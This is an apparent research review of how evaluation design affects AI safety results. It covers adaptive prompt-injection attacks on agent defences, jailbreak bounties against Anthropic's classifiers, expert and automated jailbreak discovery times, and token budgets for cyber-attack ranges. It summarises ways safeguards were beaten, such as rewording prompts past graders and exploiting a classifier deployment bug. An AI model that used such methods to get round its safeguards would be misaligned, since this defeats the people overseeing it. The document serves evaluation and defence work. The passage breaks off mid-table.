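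Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each one needs careful thought about the defence. Language models now do some of that analysis. Much of the strength of Kurakin and colleagues' general-purpose method comes from the model that runs it. Switching to a newer attacking model can therefore make a test much stronger, even if the method and number of queries stay the same.

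Across these experiments, tailoring and feedback account for most of the increase. Knowing the design helped mainly against a defence that relied on secrecy, and more attempts helped mainly against targets that were already hard to break. No study has varied all these factors on the same defence, so this ranking is tentative.

### The attackers' own choices

Nasr and colleagues had researcher degrees of freedom too. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they mostly kept the benchmark from the defence's original paper. This is reasonable for showing that a defence can be broken, but it makes the twelve success rates unsuitable for ranking the defences, as the researchers warn.

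They also didn't look for the attack that needs the least compute. Their stated aim was to learn whether a defence works at all, and they argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a day of computation on a GPU cluster can break it. A company that wants to deter casual attackers would still want to know whether the 96% success rate against MetaSecAlign took an hour or a week to reach. The median query counts give some idea, but they leave out the scenarios where search failed. The reinforcement-learning attack also started from a closed model without safety training, which most outsiders can't get.

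Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences but left out systems such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, the attack would have been certain to fail against these systems. The study therefore doesn't show that every kind of defence fails.

### Defences that have held so far

Some recent papers on new defences include an adaptive test, as Tramèr and colleagues recommended. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages from a document before the model reads it. Its designers used their full knowledge of the filter to attack it, placing two injections on the document's topic at opposite ends of the text. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one dataset and 23.2% on another with longer documents. This is a fair start, but it tests only one attack design, by the people who built the defence.

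*RAISED* (2026) trains agents to resist prompt injection and tests them with an adaptive attack that learns from rewards. In most cases the attack never earned a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* could have reported a near-zero attack success rate, but it does not count the failed runs as evidence of robustness and claims robustness only against static attacks. Athalye and colleagues had found the same problem in 2018, when attacks failed because they had no gradient to follow. Nasr and colleagues avoided it in their search attack by having another model score each failed attempt from 1 to 10, so that the attacker could tell which attempts had come close.

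Adversarial training survived stronger attacks on image classifiers, and its closest equivalent for language models is training against an attacker that keeps improving. OpenAI used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to train GPT-5.6 and describes the model as highly robust to prompt injection. GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, run over several turns or try to jailbreak the model. Results from image classifiers suggest that GPT-5.6 may be less protected against these attacks, so a convincing test would use attackers that differ from GPT-Red.

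The most promising results come from defences that don't depend on the model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But such a filter needs to be told what to look for, which is possible for a known password but not for every harmful action an agent might take.

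The Progent system addresses this wider problem by checking each action an agent takes against a set of permissions. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with Progent in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They used a small model and a single hand-written attack template, and they say the result doesn't establish that such defences are harder to beat. The attack also couldn't learn from its failures, an ability that seems to have given the other attacks much of their strength.

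CaMeL offers a stronger guarantee. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. Its designers showed that information can still leak through side channels, and nobody has yet tested CaMeL and similar systems against a broad, independent set of adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing them on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads. For example, an assistant that must do whatever a colleague asks in an email can't finish its plan before opening the email.

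## How much do the hours, skill and access of human testers matter?

Developers often describe the strength of a human test by its total hours. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran an outside bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they find. ITPro quotes the company as saying that over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. A hundred people working 10 hours each and five people working 200 hours each both total 1,000 hours. But if a jailbreak takes one person 50 hours to find, and testers don't share their progress, only the group of five can find it.

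The total also leaves out how skilled the testers were, how they were paid, what they knew about the safeguards, and whether they could continue after being caught. The best evidence on these points comes from Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, because Anthropic has published details of several rounds.

### The first bounty on Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block harmful content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, relying mostly on another Claude model to grade applicants on effort, skill and ethics. Only about 183 became active, which meant sending at least 15 queries and encountering the classifiers at least three times.

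Participants had to find one method that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high on a list of key details as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the report answered, and $95,000 in total. It described the system's design to participants. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them resubmit once.

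None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered at least seven, but none answered more than five when the researchers required as much detail as a model without safeguards gives.

The published figure of "over 3,000 hours" is an estimate. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into short intervals and counted a person as working in every interval with at least one query. They chose the interval length to match the hours that 69 participants had reported in a survey. This gave a central estimate of 4,720 hours, or 26 hours per active participant, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The published figure is close to the bottom of that range, but participants may have overstated their hours in the survey.

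Participants spent many of those hours on beating the scoring. They reworded questions until the questions looked harmless, or drew out very long answers that happened to include enough of the listed details. When the researchers sent a sample of the participants' prompts to a model with no safety training, only about 16% produced a harmful answer, probably because the rewording had changed what the prompts asked for. Most of the effort therefore didn't test whether the classifiers could stop a dangerous answer.

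Anthropic also had to decide what to count as a universal jailbreak. One report seemed to contain one, but it relied on a software error that let text through for a short time after the classifier had flagged it. The researchers attributed this to the deployment, not the classifiers. That is fair in a study of classifiers, but a criminal could have used the software error too.

The prototype was also impractical, since it would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot.

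### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demo to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, an average of about 11 hours each. A chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count probably leaves out anyone who didn't. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

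No participant in Anthropic's demo got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak, another had a borderline case, and the other two had methods that were not general enough. It paid the four of them $55,000. If the demo had closed after five days, Anthropic could have reported a second test without a universal jailbreak.

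The demo differed from the bounty in several ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer had passed, which made the attack easier. The questions covered one domain instead of four. The demo probably also used the updated classifiers, which Anthropic had trained on chemical weapons and which refused far fewer harmless requests. Nobody can tell from the two results how much each difference mattered.

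Luck could also explain the different outcomes. If people find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, a test of 4,720 hours still has a 28% chance of finding none. A reader could have concluded from the bounty that thousands of hours were not enough to break such a system, but ten days after Anthropic published that result, it reported that someone had broken one.

### The successor systems

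*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on four later systems. Its main measure is the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that elicit answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on six or more of eight questions.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
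| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cheap first classifier, stronger second one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None reported |
| Production system, which also reads the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The system in the top row is a version of the original design, which had survived the first bounty. Testers later found four universal jailbreaks in this version, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The one universal jailbreak found in the second row's system took 100 hours, nearly four times as long as the average participant spent on the first bounty.

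People spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. Its rate is the lowest in the table but is based on a single vulnerability. If the system had been no better than the one in the top row, the expected number of vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries would have been 3.7, and testers would have found at most one about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the quickest discovery on this system took 30 hours, longer than on any other. This is weak evidence too, because the quickest of 13 discoveries would be faster than a single discovery 93% of the time even if the systems were equally hard to break.

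Anthropic also changed the terms of the bounty for the last two systems. It raised the top prize to $35,000, cut the rewards for narrower attacks, replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the scoring lists, and stopped counting queries against a credit limit. Most of these changes should have made the test harder for the systems to pass. But the last one could have lowered the rate per query, because testers no longer had a reason to save queries.

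Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, using substantial effort and automated tools. A reader who saw only the results of the 569,000 bounty queries would have thought the system had none.

### What pay and rules do to an hour of testing

The first bounty paid an average of about $20 per estimated hour, and the public challenge about $15, but most participants must have earned little or nothing. A skilled tester who normally charges $150 an hour and expects a jailbreak to take 100 hours would need $15,000 to break even, or $30,000 if the chance of success were only 50%. Bounties paid by result therefore attract many people who try for a few hours but few who keep going for weeks. Paying by the hour solves this problem but gives testers less reason to work quickly or to succeed.

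Participants also aim for whatever result they are paid for. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their testers were paid as soon as they got half the detail an unguarded model would give, and might have found stronger attacks if they had had a reason to continue. When only the first winner gets a prize, as in the public challenge, everyone else has a reason to stop once someone has won.

Other rules made these tests harder on the safeguards than real use would be. Testers had a grader to confirm that an answer was right, which a criminal without training in chemistry would not have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the demo. In normal use, it could investigate people who keep triggering the classifiers and fix the weaknesses those people find. The 3,700 hours of testing therefore measured the classifiers without the monitoring around them. A test that banned people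 on detection would measure the whole system, but might end before anyone learned where the classifiers fail.

### How the size of a crowd changes the result

Suppose one person in 200 can break a certain system within a week. The chance that a group includes at least one such person is 5% for a team of 10, 60% for 183 people and 82% for 339 people. A larger group is therefore more likely to break the system, even if nobody works harder.

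The success rate per attempt can move the other way. If 10 experts make 100 attempts each and succeed on 5% of them, they have 50 successes. If 990 beginners then make 100 attempts each and succeed on 0.1% of them, the total rises to about 149 successes but the overall rate falls to 0.15%, even though the system is as safe as before.

Testers' skill affects attack success rates in large public contests such as Gray Swan's on prompt injection. These rates are useful for comparing models within a contest, provided that equally skilled people attacked each model, but they can't be compared with rates from a contest that drew different participants.

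The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided part of this problem when it analysed attacks from its Agent Security Challenge, a public contest run with Gray Swan. It selected attacks from the contest and compared their average success rate on each model with the model's score on a hard science test. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Using the same attacks on every model removes differences in effort, but it favours models that contestants weren't targeting when they wrote the attacks.

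### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

By December 2025, AISI's own specialists had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. The institute's best-known comparison of how long this took covers two models released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes for one and more than 7 hours for the other, about 40 times as long.

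The two times measure different kinds of work. For the easier model, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. For the harder model, the expert had to invent a new attack. Once that attack is public, the next person might also need only minutes.

AISI doesn't present the 40-fold increase as a general trend. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. The model that took longest to break on biological requests took much less time on other subjects, and open-weight models took very little time because attackers can remove their safeguards. AISI also expects a novice to take far longer than its experts.

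The time one or two testers take to succeed is a rough measure even of a single system. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the times of two equally skilled people attacking the same system will differ by a factor of ten or more in 18% of cases, and by a factor of 40 or more in 5%. AISI's gap is therefore probably real even if each time comes from a single success, but a three- or fivefold gap would be very weak evidence of a difference between two models.

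Testers also get better with experience. Someone who has broken 30 systems knows tricks that nobody had for the first, so a newer model that takes as long to break as an older one did may be considerably more robust. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported after a workshop on AI testing that the field had no agreed best practices and that changing the team can change the result. It suggests also testing a version of the model without safeguards for comparison. The same testers could also attack an older system whose original break time is known, which would show how much faster they have become.

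### Tests that end before anyone succeeds

Average discovery times leave out everyone who failed. Suppose one system takes an average of 200 hours to break and another takes 1,000, with a constant chance of success per hour. If every tester gives up after 30 hours, the successful ones will have taken about 15 hours on average for both systems. The difference appears only in the share of testers who succeed, which is 14% on the easier system and 3% on the harder one.

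A better estimate divides the total hours, including those of people who failed, by the number of successes. This is the simplest form of the survival analysis that researchers have used for automated attacks. For Anthropic's production system, it gives one high-risk vulnerability per 1,736 hours, compared with the 30 hours that the one successful tester spent. Both numbers are correct, but a developer who wants to know how long a large group of attackers would need should use the first. The chance of success per hour probably isn't constant, though, since the successes in the public challenge all came at the end.

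AISI's test of Fable 5 in June 2026 stopped at a deadline. SC Media reported that within a few hours the testers had a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two days, they had extended it to harmful actions that took an AI agent several steps. They did not get the model to carry out a long attack from start to finish. The time to a jailbreak is therefore a few hours, about two days or unknown, depending on what the jailbreak has to achieve. AISI warned that it had worked in a compressed period and had to adapt its methods, so these times don't measure relative robustness and aren't directly comparable with AISI's other tests.

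Anthropic used the broadest standard, a universal jailbreak that works across a wide range of hacking tasks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that nobody had found one, and cites thousands of hours of testing in total by the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. But three days after the launch, the US government restricted access to the model because Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a minor jailbreak because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a similar argument over a hacker's public claim.

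Anthropic's evidence about the weaker models gives good reason to think that the Amazon method did little harm. That evidence doesn't make the hours more informative, because they are counted only against the most demanding kind of success. Readers would have something to compare if testers also recorded the time to the first minor jailbreak and the first narrow one. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that rates jailbreaks partly by how hard they are to discover. A method that needs months of specialist work scores zero on that part, and one that is already public gets the maximum score.

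### Human hours when machines do the searching

In early 2025, automation made little difference to Anthropic's estimate of hours worked. Some participants in the first bounty used language models to help write attacks, but excluding queries that arrived too fast for a person to have typed changed the estimate by less than 150 hours. But the method counts any interval with a query as working time, so it would count a slow script left running overnight as hours of human work.

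Since then, automated attackers have taken over work that used to need experts. Anthropic describes a system built by government testers at AISI and CAISI that gradually turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, an attacker needs computing power and access to the target, so the 7 hours that an expert once spent are no longer a guide to how much effort an attack takes.

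Automated attacks allow extensive searching without human testers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated attempts against Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful goals, with a panel of three models checking every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Most successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts, while fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked. Human testers of Anthropic's production system averaged about 114 queries an hour, a rate at which 200,000 attempts would take about 1,750 hours.

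That conversion is crude, because one query from an expert who has studied the defence can achieve as much as thousands from a script. People also still contribute ideas. The government testers' system started from an existing jailbreak, and the best of a large crowd outperformed automated search in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

An hour of testing in 2026 can therefore involve much more searching than an hour in 2025, and the 1,000 hours on Fable 5 can't be compared with the 4,720 on the first prototype. Testers should report the number of people and the longest time any one person spent. They should report automated work separately, including which model ran the attacks, because a newer model can make a test much stronger without any extra human hours.

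## How does the token budget change a measured dangerous capability?

Testers who want to know what a model can do, rather than whether its safeguards hold, also have to decide how hard to try. Much of that decision is setting the token budget, which limits how much text the model may use per task. When the budget runs out, the run ends and testers normally score it as a failure. If a model needs 8 million tokens to break into a test network, it will fail every time with a budget of 2 million and get the same score as a model that couldn't break in with any budget.

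Published results often omit the budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 sources that reported scores on the benchmarks in its study, including developers' announcements, papers and leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 47 gave no time limit and 57 gave no limit on the number of turns.

### How a model can use more tokens

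Testers can use a large token budget for one long run or split it between many short ones. In a long run, the model can explore, notice a mistake and repair it. Short runs give it fresh starts, which raise the chance of at least one success, as repeated attempts do in a jailbreak test. But if every solution takes at least 5 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million tokens will all fail, while one run of 10 million might succeed.

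Long runs usually depend on context compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and without compaction a run has to end when the window is full. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI had the model write a summary whenever the transcript passed 130,000 tokens, and the summary replaced the earlier part of the transcript. Their budgets count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, so a model that rereads 100,000 tokens at every step uses 10 million in 100 steps.

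They also let the model submit up to 999 answers per run, where most benchmarks accept one, and counted the run as a success if any answer was correct. In half the runs, the model learned after each answer whether it was right. In the other half, it learned only that the answer had been saved. Another model ended the run if three answers in a row meant the same thing.

Allowing more than one answer raised the success rate on every benchmark, by 6 to 17 percentage points. The largest gain came on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, where extra answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, since an intruder can see whether a break-in worked, but less realistic for a question whose answer nobody can check. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or the last answer lowered success rates on most benchmarks.

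When a model generates several answers but only one counts, a poor choice among them can cancel the benefit of the extra tokens. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with five cheap models in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* On programming tasks, a model that wrote three programs and then picked one did 8.6 points worse on average than a model that answered once. Much of the loss came from runs in which the model failed to return a usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points at the same cost. A tester could therefore report that extra computation helps or that it hurts, depending on how they handled failed choices, a detail few readers would notice.

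### What larger budgets added on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The table gives the average gain from raising the usual published budget (or the top of its range) to the study's larger one. The last column gives the result when they split the larger budget into ten short runs instead of one long run and counted a task as solved if any run solved it.

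| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Budget in the study | Gain, points | Extra gain from ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
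| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

Longer runs barely raised HealthBench scores, but ten fresh starts raised them a lot. The two gains are on different scales, because the second counts answers above a threshold. FrontierMath showed the opposite pattern. Three of the newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored lower on it with ten short runs than with one long run. The FrontierMath results are the least certain, because the study used only 12 of its problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to 1.4 problems.

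The paper's gains on the two software benchmarks, 1.3 and 0.3 points, are small because they are measured from the largest token budgets in common use. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing on the same research, reports that performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Most of that rise comes before the paper's starting points. A developer who had tested at the low end of the usual range would have underestimated performance by far more than the table shows.

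To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget. If *y* is the score and *B* the largest budget, they calculated:

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

They called growth weak if *g* was below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is 0.3 points over the last doubling. This is a strict standard for a small benchmark. Each FrontierMath curve comes from 60 runs, so one late success adds 1.7 points, enough for the curve to count as still rising.

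A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit either. On FrontierMath, 94% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and only 6% because it had used all its tokens. With another scaffold, the model might have tried something else.

The clearest evidence that ordinary budgets are too small comes from hacking tasks. McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's results on 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of the tasks it covered were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a suite of 71 tasks, that would be about six tasks that testers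 with a 10-million-token limit would have concluded no model could solve.

### The cyber ranges and the price of another doubling

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the attacker has to combine many skills in the right order, whereas a capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges: a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

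Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same amount. If *S*(*x*) is the average number of steps completed with *x* tokens and *b* is the gain per doubling:

$$S(x) \approx S(x_0) + b \log_2\!\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)$$

Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed about 16 with 100 million. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling added a little under two steps on average. At that rate, the same gain takes 10 million more tokens when starting from 10 million, and 50 million more when starting from 50 million.

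The extra tokens are still cheap. AISI's capture-the-flag runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At similar prices, extending a run on the range from 50 million to 100 million tokens would add less than about $60.

The straight line can't continue forever, because the range has only 32 steps. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that scores on other benchmarks typically rise in a straight line only between about 20% and 80%. The upper part of the curve is also less certain for three models, which AISI ran 15 times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million.

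Whether a model completed the attack on the company network depended on the token budget. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 runs with 100 million tokens. According to AISI's later briefing, no model it tested finished the range with a budget below 30 million. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, it would have reported that no model could carry out the attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the company network range in 6 of 10 runs and the industrial range in 3 of 10, so the results also depended on which version AISI received.

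AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the hardest one in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The range had no security team defending it, AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A larger budget can't improve a score of 12 out of 12, so testers would need a harder task to find that model's limit. A larger budget might raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero, which shows only that the model failed with the budget it had.

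### Choosing a budget by cost per success

Testers can use the cost per success, counting failed attempts, to decide when to stop adding tokens. Irregular proposed this measure. With a very small budget, almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI also found this pattern in its own data and suggests that testers look for the budget with the lowest cost per success.

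The token budget that uses the fewest tokens per success can be too small for a safety test. Suppose that, out of ten runs, two succeed after 10 million tokens, two more succeed after 50 million, and the rest never succeed. With a limit of 10 million, the runs use 100 million tokens in total, or 50 million per success. With a limit of 50 million, they use 420 million, or 105 million per success, but the success rate rises from 20% to 40%. A criminal who needs to get into one particular company may be willing to pay for about twice as many tokens per success to double the chance of getting in.

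### How a fixed limit distorts a trend

AISI's results suggest that testing with a low token budget understates the ability of newer models more than that of older ones, and so understates progress. Older models soon got stuck because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a failure, so extra tokens mostly just added cost. AISI and Irregular found that since November 2025, the leading models have been able to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

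McFadyen and colleagues examined where the improvement came from on six of their benchmarks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six, solved them more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens per solved task on only four.

Sources disagree somewhat about how the curves have changed. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. AISI says that newer models gain more from extra computation. Both can be true if newer models improve at about the same rate but keep improving up to larger budgets.

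For example, suppose two models both gain 5 points every time the budget doubles, but the older one stops improving at 5 million tokens and the newer one at 40 million. With 2.5 million tokens, the older model scores 20% and the newer one 30%. With 40 million, they score 25% and 50%. The measured progress between the models is 10 points with the small budget and 25 with the large one, even though both gain the same amount from each doubling until they stop improving.

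#### Time horizons for hacking

AISI tracks progress in hacking with a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models then had horizons well above the trend.

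In the later briefing, AISI estimated horizons with 50 million tokens as well. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the strongest models' horizons rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

With the earlier doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon would be about 6 times as long after a year. If a larger budget made the exponential trend 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and be about 17 times as long after a year. A government that relied on the slower trend would expect much more time to prepare.

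The figure of 14 hours is less certain than the increase itself. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more, so the estimate extrapolates a fitted curve beyond the data. Experts' actual times are known for only a little over a third of the tasks, and the rest are estimated.

#### Longer tasks need more tokens

A low token limit reduces the horizon because it cuts off the longest tasks first. Agents needed more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, both on AISI's hacking tasks and on a set of software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The relation was roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long takes an agent about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. The pattern held even for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on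 each task, which suggests that wasted tokens aren't the main reason.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that people often confuse two reasons a model may use more tokens. The task may be larger, in which case a person would also spend more hours on it. Or the model may use more tokens relative to what a person would cost for the same task, improving its performance through extra compute. To separate the two, Redwood proposes measuring the model's cost as a share of the human cost. The paper's charts use invented data, and Redwood only suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind.

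AISI's prices support that view for hacking. An expert paid $100 an hour would cost $1,200 for a 12-hour task, while AISI's most expensive run cost less than $60, or under 5% of that. A 50-million-token limit is therefore far from extravagant. When a much lower limit stops a model halfway through a long task, the model has often had only a fraction of the tokens it needed.

Brute force probably plays some part too. If the limit only cut off long tasks, and token use rose in proportion to human time, a budget 20 times as large should make the horizon about 20 times as long. AISI's estimate for the strongest models rose only sevenfold, although the shortage of long tasks makes it hard to know how much further it would have risen.

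### Why some testers keep a low limit

AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens mainly because a time horizon can't be measured unless a model fails some tasks, and it said at the time that the limit understates what the models can do. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the limit. AISI wrote that success rates without the limit were too high to calculate horizons. The later estimate for 50 million tokens used a statistical method that can still give a result when a model solves nearly every task, but the method can't make up for the lack of harder tasks.

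The second reason is comparability. AISI had years of results at 2.5 million tokens, and if it had changed the limit for each new model, it could not have told whether a higher score came from a better model or a bigger budget. METR (2026) also lists distinguishing between strong models as a reason to keep spending fixed, and considers a score at a single budget adequate if performance levels off early. On HealthBench, for instance, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a test with 10 million tokens would have cost more and shown almost nothing new.

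Cost is the third reason. Testers need many tasks and several runs of each. At AISI's average of $10 per run, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. AISI can afford this, but a university group that wants to compare 20 models might not be able to. Costs also rise quickly when gains are logarithmic, because each further gain of the same size requires doubling the token budget again.

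These are good reasons to keep a low-budget score for comparing models, but they don't justify using it to say that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Even comparisons are skewed, because the token limit lowers newer models' scores more than older models' scores. Harder tasks would solve the measurement problem without hiding what the models can do. AISI has started to build them, but they are expensive to make, and few experts have time to provide human results for comparison.

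### Comparing models at matched budgets

McFadyen and colleagues advise testers to evaluate all models over the same wide range of token budgets and to report the whole curve of performance against budget. They also want testers to state how many answers and runs they allowed and what feedback the model received. With the curve, a reader can compare two models at both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens and see whether either was still improving when the test stopped. Brown made a similar proposal in a talk at ICML 2026, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, and added that developers' safety frameworks should account for realistic uses that involve a lot of computation.

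The same number of tokens can cost very different amounts depending on the model. In Yang and colleagues' study, a million output tokens cost $20 from Claude Opus 5.5 and $1.20 from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Someone with a fixed sum could buy almost 17 times as many output tokens from the cheaper model, and a comparison that gave both models the same number of tokens wouldn't show this advantage.

Testers also have to choose how to draw the curves. McFadyen and colleagues used a method that takes less compute than separate runs at each budget. They ran each model with a large budget and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The score for a budget of 1 million tokens is then the share of runs that had succeeded by that point. METR points out that the two methods are equivalent only if the model doesn't plan around its limit. A model that knew it had only 1 million tokens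 might take shortcuts and succeed more often than the curve indicates, so the single-budget method could exaggerate how much a larger budget helps. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

AISI is trying to make such tests cheaper by predicting results at large budgets from smaller ones. Extending the logarithmic pattern is not enough, because the prediction must also include the point at which the curve flattens. In the invented example of two models with the same gain per doubling, nobody could tell from runs below 5 million tokens that one would stop at 25% and the other would reach 50%.

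## How do fine-tuning, tools and prompting change the result?

A large token budget helps only if the model can use it. A model without web access can't look anything up online, and one that refuses at the first step leaves the remaining tokens unused. Testers therefore also choose the prompt, tools and scaffold, and decide whether to fine-tune the model first. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

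### Scaffolds and tools

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model splits up the task, does the work and checks it in three separate roles. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without access to tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The design gave each model three attempts per scaffold at 53 easier and 86 harder questions.

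The table gives the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, technical errors counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
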